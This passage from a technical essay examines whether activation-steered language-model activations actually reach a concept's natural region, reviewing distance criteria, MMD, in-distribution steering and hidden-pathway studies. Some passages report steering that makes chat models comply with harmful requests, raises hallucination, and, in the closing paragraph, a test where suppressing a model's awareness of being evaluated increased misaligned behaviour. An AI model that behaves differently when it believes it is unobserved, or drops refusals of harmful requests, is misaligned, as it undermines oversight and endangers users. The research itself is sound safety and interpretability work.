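A researcher might check for arrival by comparing the mean of the steered activations with the mean of the natural positives. With the difference-of-means vector, this check always succeeds at α = 1. If the negatives have mean *μ*₀ and covariance *Σ*₀, and the positives have mean *μ*₁ and covariance *Σ*₁, then adding *μ*₁ − *μ*₀ to every negative gives a mean of

*μ*₀ + (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) = *μ*₁.

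The covariance remains *Σ*₀, because adding a constant doesn't change how activations vary. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) note this in *Representation Surgery* and prove that this shift is the smallest affine change that matches the means, measured by the average squared distance moved.

The steered negatives have the same distribution as the positives only if the two groups are shifted copies of each other. Braun observes that the groups have similar shapes along the difference-of-means line, but this covers only one of 4,096 dimensions. A fuller check uses Mahalanobis distance, computed with the positives' covariance. After steering at α = 1, the negatives' average squared distance from *μ*₁ is the trace of *Σ*₁⁻¹*Σ*₀. For natural positives in *d* dimensions, the average is *d*. In the two-dimensional example, the steered negatives average 0/0.25 + 1.33/0.25, or about 5.3, while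 the positives average 2.

Small differences in covariance add up in high dimensions. Suppose both groups are Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions and the negatives have 5 per cent more variance in every direction. A boundary that encloses 95 per cent of natural positives will then enclose only about 28 per cent of the steered negatives. A low landing rate in the full space may therefore reflect a general difference between the two sets of texts, such as more varied topics among the negatives. The matched sentences help rule this out.

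Singh and colleagues also derive a map that matches both the mean and the covariance. It replaces *h* with *W*(*h* − *μ*₀) + *μ*₁, where

*W* = *Σ*₀^(−1/2)(*Σ*₀^(1/2)*Σ*₁*Σ*₀^(1/2))^(1/2)*Σ*₀^(−1/2).

In the two-dimensional example, the negatives have no spread in the first coordinate, so the map can't give them any. But if we match the spread of the second coordinate, we multiply that coordinate by 0.43. This moves (0, 2) to (3, 0.87), and all the negatives reach the target region.

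They compared the two maps on short biographies, moving the activations of men's biographies towards those of women's, and then checked how often an activation and its nearest neighbours shared a gender. When the map matched the covariance as well as the mean, about 52 per cent of the 128 nearest neighbours did, which is the rate expected by chance. Matching only the means left more clustering by gender. Matching both still doesn't guarantee that activations reach the target region, because this kind of matching relies on Gaussian assumptions, as *MidSteer* (2026) notes. For example, a group with two clusters can have the same mean and covariance as a group with one.

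### Scoring the steered layer with a probe

A linear probe at the steered layer is circular as a test of arrival. The score of a steered activation is

*w*·(*h* + α*v*) − *t* = (*w*·*h* − *t*) + α*w*·*v*.

Steering raises every activation's score by α*w*·*v*, regardless of where the activation started or what the later layers do. If *v* is the difference of means, *w*·*v* is the gap between the average scores of the positives and the negatives, so at α = 1 the steered negatives have the same average score as the positives.

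Moving the probe to a later layer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so α*v* is still part of the activation at later layers. This alone adds α*w*′·*v* to the score of a later probe with weights *w*′. Subtracting that amount from the change in score gives the contribution of the layers in between. The same caution applies to the last-layer classifiers of Raval and colleagues if the steering also acted on the token those classifiers scored.

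### Too close to the centroid

In high dimensions, an activation can be too close to the centre of a region to be a typical member of it. Suppose, as in the earlier midpoint example, that activations vary independently in 4,096 coordinates, each with variance 1. Natural positives then lie about 64 from their centroid, with 95 per cent of them between 62.6 and 65.4.

Now suppose the negatives have the same shape as the positives and the two means are 10 units apart. A typical negative is then √(4,096 + 100), or 64.8, from the positives' centroid. Moving it 80 per cent of the way to the centroid leaves it about 13 away, closer than any natural example would be. A one-sided criterion, which sets only a maximum distance, still admits it. A two-sided criterion also sets a minimum, and the one in the table admits the middle 95 per cent of natural distances.

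| Activations | Typical distance | Pass one-sided | Pass two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural positives | 64 | 95% | 95% |
| Unsteered negatives | 64.8 | 70% | 80% |
| Negatives plus the difference of means | 64 | 95% | 95% |
| Negatives moved 80% to the centroid | 13 | 100% | 0% |

Another problem appears in the second row, where most unsteered negatives pass both criteria. They pass even though the two groups are ten standard deviations apart along the difference of means, far enough for a probe to separate them almost perfectly. The distance adds up variation in 4,096 coordinates, and the concept changes that total by less than it usually varies between examples. The procedure therefore records how many unsteered negatives pass.

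One remedy is to measure distance in about 20 coordinates, including the position along the difference of means. In this example, almost no unsteered negatives would pass a 95 per cent boundary in those coordinates. A separate two-sided check on the remaining 4,076 coordinates would catch activations that seem typical in the small subspace but are unusual elsewhere.

### Choosing a criterion

Mahalanobis distance is a natural first measure of whether steered activations reach the target region. *Genesis Steering* assumes that activations at the same Mahalanobis distance from the mean are equally likely. This assumption fails when the activations form a ring or several clusters, whose mean may lie where there are no activations.

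The covariance is also difficult to estimate. With 500 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the sample has no variation in at least 3,597 directions. The usual remedy is to add ε times the identity matrix, but in those directions ε alone determines how much deviation counts as unusual. A very small ε makes new natural positives look extremely far away, while a very large one makes the measure approach ordinary Euclidean distance. Researchers should choose ε on the fitting portion and check that the landing rate doesn't change much under other reasonable values.

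A nearest-neighbour criterion does not require the region to be an ellipse. The researcher measures the distance from each steered activation to its tenth-nearest natural positive and compares it with the same distance for held-out positives. This criterion also needs a lower limit, because an upper limit alone would accept the centroid. In the 4,096-dimensional example, two natural positives are typically about 91 apart, while the centroid is only 64 from each of them.

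Cluster responsibility is a poor criterion by itself because it can be near 1 for an activation outside the region, as it was for the steered point (3, 2) earlier. The activation's density under the component is more useful if the researcher calibrates it on both sides.

The convex hull of a set of examples, which contains every weighted average of them, works as a target region in two dimensions but fails badly in thousands. The hull of 1,000 examples lies in a flat subspace of at most 999 dimensions, so a new natural positive in 4,096 dimensions will almost never fall inside it. Yet the hull always contains the mean of the examples, which is not a typical activation. Reducing the data to a few coordinates makes a hull usable, though it still includes any gaps between clusters.

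Another approach is to train a classifier to tell steered activations from natural positives. If it does no better than chance on held-out pairs, the two groups are hard to distinguish. The classifier must be nonlinear, because adding the full difference-of-means vector to the negatives gives them the same mean as the positives. Singh and colleagues draw on an earlier theorem that when two groups have equal means, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for convex losses such as logistic loss. In a two-dimensional example, negatives steered to α = 1 lie on the line from (3, −2) to (3, 2). A quadratic classifier can recognise many of them because their second coordinates are too large in magnitude, but a linear one does no better than a constant guess.

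A flexible classifier can also distinguish steered activations from those of naturally hostile reviews for reasons unrelated to hostility. A friendly review steered towards hostility still contains friendly words, and its activation may carry traces of them. The classifier could use those traces even if the activation had everything that matters for hostility. It therefore tests whether the two groups are identical, which is stricter than testing whether the concept is present.

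A single distance can replace a classifier for comparing groups of activations. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, used the Fréchet distance, which compares means and covariances. They trained diffusion models on a billion activations to turn random noise into realistic activations. For Llama 1B, the distance between real activations and those generated by the largest model was 0.53, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real ones. For reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, the distance was 1.99.

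They then added noise to steered activations and used the diffusion model to remove it, which moved the activations towards the natural distribution. In their tests on features, personas and sentiment, this improved the trade-off between expressing the concept and writing fluently. This suggests that unnatural activations cause part of the damage from steering. However, the diffusion model was trained on all kinds of text, with no labels for the concept, so an activation that fits the natural distribution may lie anywhere within it, including among the negatives.

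Luo and colleagues also found that steering vectors often had to be at least about as long as the activations themselves. If the class means are much closer together than that, adding a vector that long moves the activation far past the target region, so the landing rate could be close to zero at the strength that steers behaviour best.

### In-Distribution Steering

Some methods use the target region to set the steering strength. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) chooses, for each activation, the largest strength that keeps the steered activation inside the region. To define the region, it takes last-token activations from prompts on which the model does or doesn't show the behaviour, and reduces them to the principal components that explain 40 per cent of the variance. It then places the boundary at the 95th percentile of the Mahalanobis distances for activations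 from prompts on which the model shows the behaviour.

Along the steering line, the squared distance is a quadratic function of α, so the largest permitted strength has an exact formula. Writing *h*, *v* and *μ* for the activation, steering vector and positive mean in the reduced space, let

- *a* = *v*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*v*
- *b* = 2*v*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*h* − *μ*)
- *c* = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*h* − *μ*) − ε²

where ε is now the boundary distance. If *b*² − 4*ac* is at least zero, the line meets the region, and the method uses

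α = (−*b* + √(*b*² − 4*ac*))/(2*a*).

Otherwise the line misses, and the method uses −*b*/(2*a*), the strength that brings the activation closest to the region.

In the two-dimensional example, the 95 per cent boundary is a circle of radius 0.97 around (3, 0). From (0, 0), the largest permitted strength is 1.32, which moves the activation to (3.97, 0). From (0, 2), the steering line misses the circle, so the method uses a strength of 1, which moves the activation to (3, 2), outside the circle. Adapting the strength cannot bring an activation into a region that its steering line doesn't cross.

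Vogels and colleagues tested the method on six models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. They compared it with fixed steering strengths and with MERA, which sets the strength using a linear probe. Their score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrected, or negative if steering made matters worse. Their method had the highest average score across three open-ended tasks in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.64, compared with 0.33 for a fixed strength of 1. Its text was slightly less fluent, with a perplexity (how unexpected the text is; lower is better) of 4.60 instead of 4.13.

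The gain was not uniform. On the refusal task in Gemma 2 2B, the fixed strength scored 0.93 with a perplexity of 6.86, and the adaptive strength scored 0.92 with a perplexity of 7.85. MERA scored 0.01 with a perplexity of 18.10 and produced repetitive fragments. Its steering strengths were on average more than twice as large as the adaptive ones, which fits the explanation that it pushed activations out of the natural distribution.

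These results are evidence that limiting the strength in this way is useful, but they don't establish that the activations reached the target region. The method sets α by the same criterion that a test of this would apply, so a different criterion is needed to measure how often the activations reach the region. The method also discards components that hold 60 per cent of the variance, and an activation could be unusual in any of them. It calibrates the region at the last prompt token but steers at other positions, where natural positives may lie elsewhere. Whenever the line crosses the region, the method puts the activation on the far edge, where few natural examples lie.

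In one of their ablations on Gemma 2 2B, allowing activations to go slightly further from the positive examples tended to improve the steering score. If the behaviour vanished at the edge of the region, a looser boundary should have lowered the score. But the 95th percentile boundary is a convention, and the later layers could respond to a larger region than the one natural examples fill.

### A two-sample statistic

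*Kernelized Activation Steering* builds on a statistical test for whether two samples come from the same distribution. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, give each activation *x* the score

Π(*x*) = average of *k*(*x*, *b*) over positives *b* − average of *k*(*x*, *a*) over negatives *a*.

The kernel *k* measures the similarity between two activations *x* and *y*. The main kernel used is exp(−|*x* − *y*|²/(2σ²)), where σ is the median distance between examples. It equals 1 for identical activations and falls with distance. The score is high where positive examples are more common than negative ones. Steering moves each activation in the direction that raises its score fastest, so the direction can depend on where the activation starts.

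If *k*(*x*, *y*) is the ordinary product *x*·*y*, the method reduces to adding the difference of means, and the score depends only on the means. Abdullaev and colleagues illustrate this weakness with an example in which the positives form two clusters and the negatives lie between them. A single shift can then move an activation into the gap between the clusters, while their method moves it towards the nearer cluster.

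They compared how often each method got chat models to comply with 100 harmful requests. Their method succeeded 96 per cent of the time in Qwen2.5 7B and 86 per cent in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 91 and 76 per cent for the difference-of-means vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, both reached 94 per cent. On multiple-choice questions with a prompt discouraging hallucination, their method raised the probability of a hallucinated answer in Gemma from 24 to 55 per cent, and the difference-of-means vector raised it to 44. Neither had much effect on sycophancy. A direction that varies with the starting point therefore helps in some cases, but these experiments measured behaviour, not whether the steered activations reached the target region.

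The score Π would be a poor test of whether steered activations reach the target region. The method steers by raising Π, which partly guarantees a high score. Like other one-sided measures, Π is also unreliable near the centroid. In the 4,096-dimensional example, setting σ to the median distance, about 90.5, gives the positives' centroid a score 28 per cent higher than that of a typical natural positive.

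The underlying test statistic, called maximum mean discrepancy, is better suited to checking arrival. It compares a group of steered activations *s* with a group of held-out positives *b*:

MMD² = average *k*(*s*, *s*′) + average *k*(*b*, *b*′) − 2 × average *k*(*s*, *b*).

Here *s*′ and *b*′ are other members of the same groups as *s* and *b*. With this kernel, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are identical. To judge whether a measured value could be due to chance, the researcher pools the two groups, reassigns their labels at random many times, and recalculates MMD² each time.

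In the 4,096-dimensional example, MMD² between the unsteered negatives and the positives is about 0.007. Adding the difference of means reduces it to zero, because the two groups in this example are shifted copies of each other. Moving the negatives 80 per cent of the way to the centroid raises it to 0.045, so by this measure interpolation makes them less like the positives than they were before steering. This is a property of the idealised example, but it is a good reason to report a group comparison alongside the landing rate when testing centroid steering. Abdullaev and colleagues did not study centroid steering, but it performed well in the earlier comparison by Shafran and colleagues.

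### Activations that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a stronger-sounding claim, that steering almost surely (with probability 1) takes activations to places no prompt can reach. There are only countably many prompts, and a fixed model turns each into definite activations, so the reachable activations are only countably many points in a continuous space. For a prompt to reproduce a steered activation, that activation would have to match one of these points exactly.

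In their proof, Mishra and colleagues consider the squared distance between one prompt's steered activation and another prompt's natural activation. This distance is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is positive, so the function is not zero everywhere. Randomly initialised weights therefore have zero probability of producing an exact match, and they use an earlier result to extend this conclusion to models after a finite amount of training.

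The theorems cover random vectors and difference-of-means vectors. They also show that if a vector is chosen to produce an exact match at one token, the activations almost surely differ again at the next. The theorem for difference-of-means vectors assumes that no token position holds the same token in every positive prompt or in every negative prompt. Chat prompts break this assumption because they share opening markers, but markers common to both groups should largely cancel in the difference. The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, so it doesn't cover rounding in practice.

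A steered activation can be unreachable and still lie in the concept's region. A region with volume, like the disc, contains only countably many reachable activations, so almost every point in it is unreachable. For example, adding (3, 0) to (0, 0.6) gives (3, 0.6), which is well inside the disc but almost surely matches no prompt's activation exactly. The same would be true of a natural positive after adding a billionth of a unit of random noise. Activations can also be reachable but outside the region, as all natural negatives are.

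Mishra and colleagues' experiments measure distances, so they bear more directly on whether steered activations reach the target region. They used three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and steering vectors for refusal and for an evil persona, with ten prompts for each. They tried to recover each prompt with an algorithm called SipIt, which tests every token in the vocabulary, one position at a time. It recovered the prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token every time with steered ones. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths.

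We would expect the last result even if steering reached the region perfectly, so it does not show that steering fails. In the 4,096-dimensional example, a negative steered by the difference of means is 10 units from its original position and about 91 from any other natural activation, including the positives. Its nearest neighbour is therefore the activation it came from, even though steered negatives have the same distribution as the positives. A nearest-neighbour test of arrival should exclude the starting activation and compare the remaining distances with those between natural positives.

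Mishra and colleagues also tried to use prompts to reproduce the effect of refusal steering. They placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests paired with compliant answers before the test request. In Llama 3.2 1B, 32 or more examples often made the model comply, as steering does, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.

This still doesn't settle whether the steered activations missed a region for compliance. Adding 64 examples changes much more than the model's willingness to answer, and the activations under two different sets of examples might be just as far apart. Measuring that distance would provide a baseline. Researchers could then fit the region to activations from prompts on which the model complied, using several sets of examples, and check whether the steered activations fall within the spread of those activations.

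## Why a change in output does not show that the activation arrived

Steering can change a model's output without moving the activation into the target region, and it can move the activation there without changing the output. If a researcher measures both whether the output changed and whether the activation reached the region, using a criterion for the latter calibrated on held-out natural examples, there are four possible results.

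| Activation | Output | Evidence about the distribution | Evidence about the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived | changes | the vector carries negatives to where positives lie | the later layers respond inside the region, and perhaps outside it too |
| Arrived | stays the same | the vector carries negatives to where positives lie | the later layers do not read the concept from this layer and position alone |
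| Missed | changes | the vector does not reproduce the natural difference | the later layers respond outside the region, through a linear readout or an unnatural route |
| Missed | stays the same | the vector does not reproduce the natural difference | consistent with a region, but also with a vector unrelated to the concept |

Steering that misses the region but still changes the output can be good evidence for a direction. In the two-dimensional example, steering from (0, 2) misses the disc, but the miss doesn't matter if the later layers use only the first coordinate. The evidence is strongest when the text stays coherent, the effect never falls as steering gets stronger, and adding vectors at right angles to the readout's weights has no effect. Without these checks, the output may have changed for some other reason.

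### Measured cases

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), Shih, Winnicki and Darve reported results close to all four cases. They gave models ten worked examples of a task, followed by a query. A correct prompt paired each input with its right output, while a shuffled prompt reassigned the outputs. They tested a Qwen model on putting verbs into the past tense and a Llama model on translating English into Spanish.

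Every intervention started from a shuffled prompt and changed the activation at its last token. The intervention's score was the increase in the right answer's log-probability relative to an alternative's, divided by the increase from copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and all later ones. A score of 1 therefore means that the intervention produced as large an increase as the copying did.

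| Change to the activation at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with the correct prompt's activation | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the steering vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add the steering vector, shortened to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add other vectors as long as the full steering vector | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

The replacement in the first row put the activation exactly at its target but had almost no effect, possibly because the shuffled examples remained at earlier token positions, where later layers could still use them.

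The steering vectors worked much better, although they were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, the vector's length was 210.8 and the typical natural difference was 2.74, so a typical steered activation ended up at least 208 from its matched target. It therefore very likely missed the concept's region, but this is not certain, because activations for different queries may lie much further apart than those for two versions of one prompt.

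In Llama, vectors of the same length but in other directions gave little or no improvement. In Qwen, three of them did slightly better than the intended vector, so successful steering in Qwen is weak evidence that the intended vector represents the task. Shih and colleagues also subtracted the steering vector a few layers after adding it, which removed the task-specific effect. They found no sign that steering had quickly created a task state that could persist without the vector.

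They did find such a state in another experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one, including a bit that depended on the order of the moves. When they flipped this bit in the activation but left the written text unchanged, the model applied the next move to the new value in 80 per cent of cases for one set of rules and 91 per cent for another. Random edits of the same rank had this effect in about 2 per cent of cases. Taking the new value from a single real prompt worked just as well, and the model mostly followed the current move rather than that prompt's continuation.

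Under the first set of rules, a steering vector produced the intended next state on 64 per cent of held-out examples, so its effect on the output seems nearly the same as the edit's. However, the two changes to the activation had a median cosine similarity of only 0.25, and at most 13 per cent of the steering vector's energy lay in the subspace that the edit used.

### How far interventions move activations from natural ones

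Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, measured this problem for three common methods:

- Mean-difference patching is additive steering with a difference of means. They tested it at every layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 100 contexts and four token positions.
- Sparse-autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it. They tested 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model.
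- Distributed alignment search learns new coordinates in which one block of numbers carries a chosen variable, then copies that block from one activation into another. They tested 1,000 activations from a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters.

Grant and colleagues compared the altered activations with natural ones using earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that points in one group must travel to match the other group. Two natural samples never match exactly, so as a baseline they also measured the distance between natural activations and the natural counterparts that the interventions were meant to imitate. The distances for all three methods exceeded this baseline. They stress that exceeding it does not by itself invalidate a method or its conclusions.

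They also prove that, for almost any region, copying individual coordinates from one activation in the region to another can produce a point outside it. For example, (4, 0) and (3, 1) are both on the edge of the disc of radius 1 around (3, 0). Combining the first coordinate of (4, 0) with the second coordinate of (3, 1) gives (4, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Among convex sets, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem.

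### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the computation that a claim is about. Let ψ be that computation and *X* a set of natural activations. A shift *v* belongs to the behavioural null space if

ψ(*x* + *v*) = ψ(*x*) for every *x* in *X*.

If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W*, adding any *v* with *Wv* = 0 to the input doesn't change the result. Similarly, a miss under a linear readout is harmless because the error lies in coordinates that the readout ignores. But the same error could undermine a claim about a step inside ψ, so whether it is harmless depends on the claim.

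A divergence is harmful, or "pernicious" in their terms, if it changes the output through a hidden pathway. This is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive for natural activations but becomes active under the intervention. Their example is a small circuit with four input coordinates and three units. Writing ReLU(*x*) for the larger of *x* and 0, the units are

- *u*₁ = ReLU(0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)
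- *u*₂ = ReLU(*h*₂ − 0.5)
- *u*₃ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄).

The score is *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural examples, with mean (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B. The steering vector from B to A is the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Coordinates | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *u*₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
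| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint of the A examples | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Steering changes the output for case 1 of class B to class A, but only through *u*₃, which equals 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. No natural example activates that unit, so the change in output does not confirm that the vector carries class A, although it appears to.

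The midpoint scores 0 although both of its endpoints belong to class A, so class A is not convex. The midpoint is also the mean of class A, so steering by the mean difference would move an activation from the mean of class B to a point where class A is absent. Steering succeeds here only because the two B examples differ from their mean in the fourth coordinate. After steering, one is 0.5 below the midpoint in that coordinate, which activates *u*₃, and the other is 0.5 above it, which activates *u*₁.

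An interpolation test could easily miss this failure of convexity. At the point (1 − *t*, *t*, 1, 0) between the two A examples, the score is 0.25 − 0.5*t* up to the midpoint and *t* − 0.5 after it, so it is zero only at *t* = 0.5. A test at ten evenly spaced points would skip the midpoint and find no failure.

Case 2 of class B crosses the boundary without activating the hidden unit. After steering, its three units have the values 0.25, 0 and 0, the same as in case 1 of class A, so every later layer must process the two identically. Yet both steered activations are at a distance of 0.87 from each of the natural A examples. A record of which units are active can show which steered activation uses a hidden pathway, but distance alone cannot.

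Grant and colleagues also project the steered activations onto the convex hull of class A, and the projected activations no longer cross the boundary. They take this to confirm that divergence caused the original effect. But both projections land on the midpoint, where the score is 0 because the class has a gap there. Case 2 also loses its positive score, although it never used the hidden unit. The projection therefore can't distinguish harmful from harmless divergence in this circuit.

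### Changes that appear only in other contexts

A hidden pathway can also cause trouble later. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a context value *c* and a third class, C. The scores become

- A: *u*₁ + *u*₂ + 0.5*u*₃
- B: 0.25
- C: *u*₃ + *c* − 1.

The circuit outputs the answer with the highest score, and A wins a tie with B. For the steered case 1, the scores for A, B and C are 0.25, 0.25 and *c* − 0.5, so the circuit outputs A when *c* is below 0.75 and C when it is above. None of the four natural examples produces C until *c* exceeds 1.25. The intervention would therefore look successful if tested only at low values of *c*, even though it has changed how the circuit behaves in other contexts. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null space and testing interventions across contexts, but accept that nobody can test every context.

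### Keeping interventions close to natural activations

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues train distributed alignment search with an additional loss. For each intervention, they find natural activations that have the variable values the intervention should produce, and average them to get a target *t*. If the altered activation is *ĥ*, the loss is

½|*ĥ* − *t*|² − ½cos(*ĥ*, *t*),

where cos is cosine similarity. In the 7-billion-parameter model, giving this loss a small weight reduced earth mover's distance while keeping accuracy, the share of interventions that produced the predicted output.

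They then tried a version that applies only to the coordinates carrying the variables, on synthetic data with ten classes. Training on outputs alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 and an accuracy of 99.7 per cent on held-out classes, while training on the new loss alone gave 0.007 and 99.9 per cent. So two methods can have almost the same accuracy even though one moves activations more than four times as far from natural ones.

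Across 30 training runs, divergence also explained 73 per cent of the variation in how accurately an alignment transferred to a different set of classes. The slope was −0.34, so reducing divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 would correspond to a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy. The runs also came from three training methods, which may differ in other ways that affect transfer. The result is good evidence that divergence and transfer are linked in a simple setting, but not that reducing divergence would help language models much.

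Averaging can also put the target *t* where the concept is absent. This would happen if the variable were class A in the ReLU circuit, because *t* would be the midpoint. The language model experiment avoided this problem by generating a matching natural activation for each intervention. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reliably identify harmful divergence, and that their loss reduces harmless divergence too.

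### What output scores measure

Benchmarks for steering usually score the text a model writes. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, they sampled ten instructions and generated a response to each at 14 steering strengths. A judge model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 separately for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was.

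The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which penalises a low rating heavily. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half. They also measured how well each method detected concepts in text, using the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

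| Method | Detection | Steering, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

These scores are useful for choosing a method, and they show that a vector can detect a concept very well and still steer badly. But reporting only the best strength discards the part of the dose-response curve that could distinguish a direction from a region. Suppose we steer from (0, 0) at strengths 0.5, 1 and 2. The concept ratings are 1, 2 and 2 if the readout is linear, and 0, 2 and 0 if it is the disc. If fluency collapses at strength 2, strength 1 gives the best result in both cases, so they receive the same score.

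Wu and colleagues plotted the ratings across strengths. As strength increased, the concept rating rose and then fell in the earlier layers, but rose fairly steadily in the later ones. Instruction-following got worse throughout, so general damage could explain the fall just as well as the concept being a region could.

How a study selects the best strength also affects the score. Shafran and colleagues used a similar judge with 15 strengths, but reported the highest-scoring set of completions without rescoring that strength on new completions. If all 15 strengths were equally good and each average had an independent error of 0.1, the highest average would be about 0.17 too high. Shafran and colleagues also tried both signs for sparse-autoencoder features, which gave those features more chances to score well by luck, so any resulting bias would have worked against their own method.

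We also can't tell from output scores which vector the model itself uses. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* explains this with a linear approximation. If *J* is the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into a change in the output scores, then *v* and *v* + *n* have the same effect on the scores whenever *Jn* = 0. But the two vectors may move the activation to very different places, and only one of those places may be in the target region.

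The paper tested five traits, such as politeness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which the researchers considered negligible. How much this proves depends on the length of the original vector, since a small addition to a long vector would make little difference.

Two Llama vectors for sentiment had a cosine similarity of −0.54, but their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The vectors may have shared a component that the model uses, or neither may have had much effect. Comparing the outputs under each vector with unsteered outputs would help distinguish these explanations.

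A better average on the target behaviour also does not show that steering affected only that behaviour. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social stereotypes suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models.

### When the output is enough

Someone who only wants to control a model can reasonably reply that the output is what matters. If a vector makes reviews hostile on varied prompts and keeps them fluent, the user doesn't need the activations to look natural. In Shih and colleagues' experiment, requiring a natural activation at one layer would have meant choosing the intervention that had almost no effect.

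This reply holds for claims about behaviour under the conditions tested, such as "at this strength, 80 per cent of reviews became hostile and remained readable", and for comparisons between methods on the same prompts, such as the finding that prompting did best on AxBench. It can also hold for predictions about similar prompts if the tests are numerous and varied enough, although a hidden pathway may still cause a failure in an untested context.

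The reply doesn't support claims about why the output changed. Successful steering at one strength doesn't establish that the concept is a direction, that the vector matches the model's own representation, or that stronger steering will keep working. It also doesn't show that ordinary users could produce the same behaviour by prompting. Mishra and colleagues therefore argue that safety evaluations should treat steering and prompting separately. A vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests shows a risk when people can edit the model's activations, but not necessarily when a service accepts only text.

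Some safety tests use steering to estimate how a model would behave in a different natural state, so it matters whether the activation arrived at that state. Mishra and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude 4.5, in which the model gave almost no unsafe responses under standard conditions. Steering that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested increased unsafe behaviour, and the rate of misaligned behaviour reached 8 per cent with one vector. That rate describes the steered model. Before using it to estimate what the model would do if it really believed the test was ordinary use, we would also need evidence that steering reproduced the relevant parts of that state without activating some other pathway.
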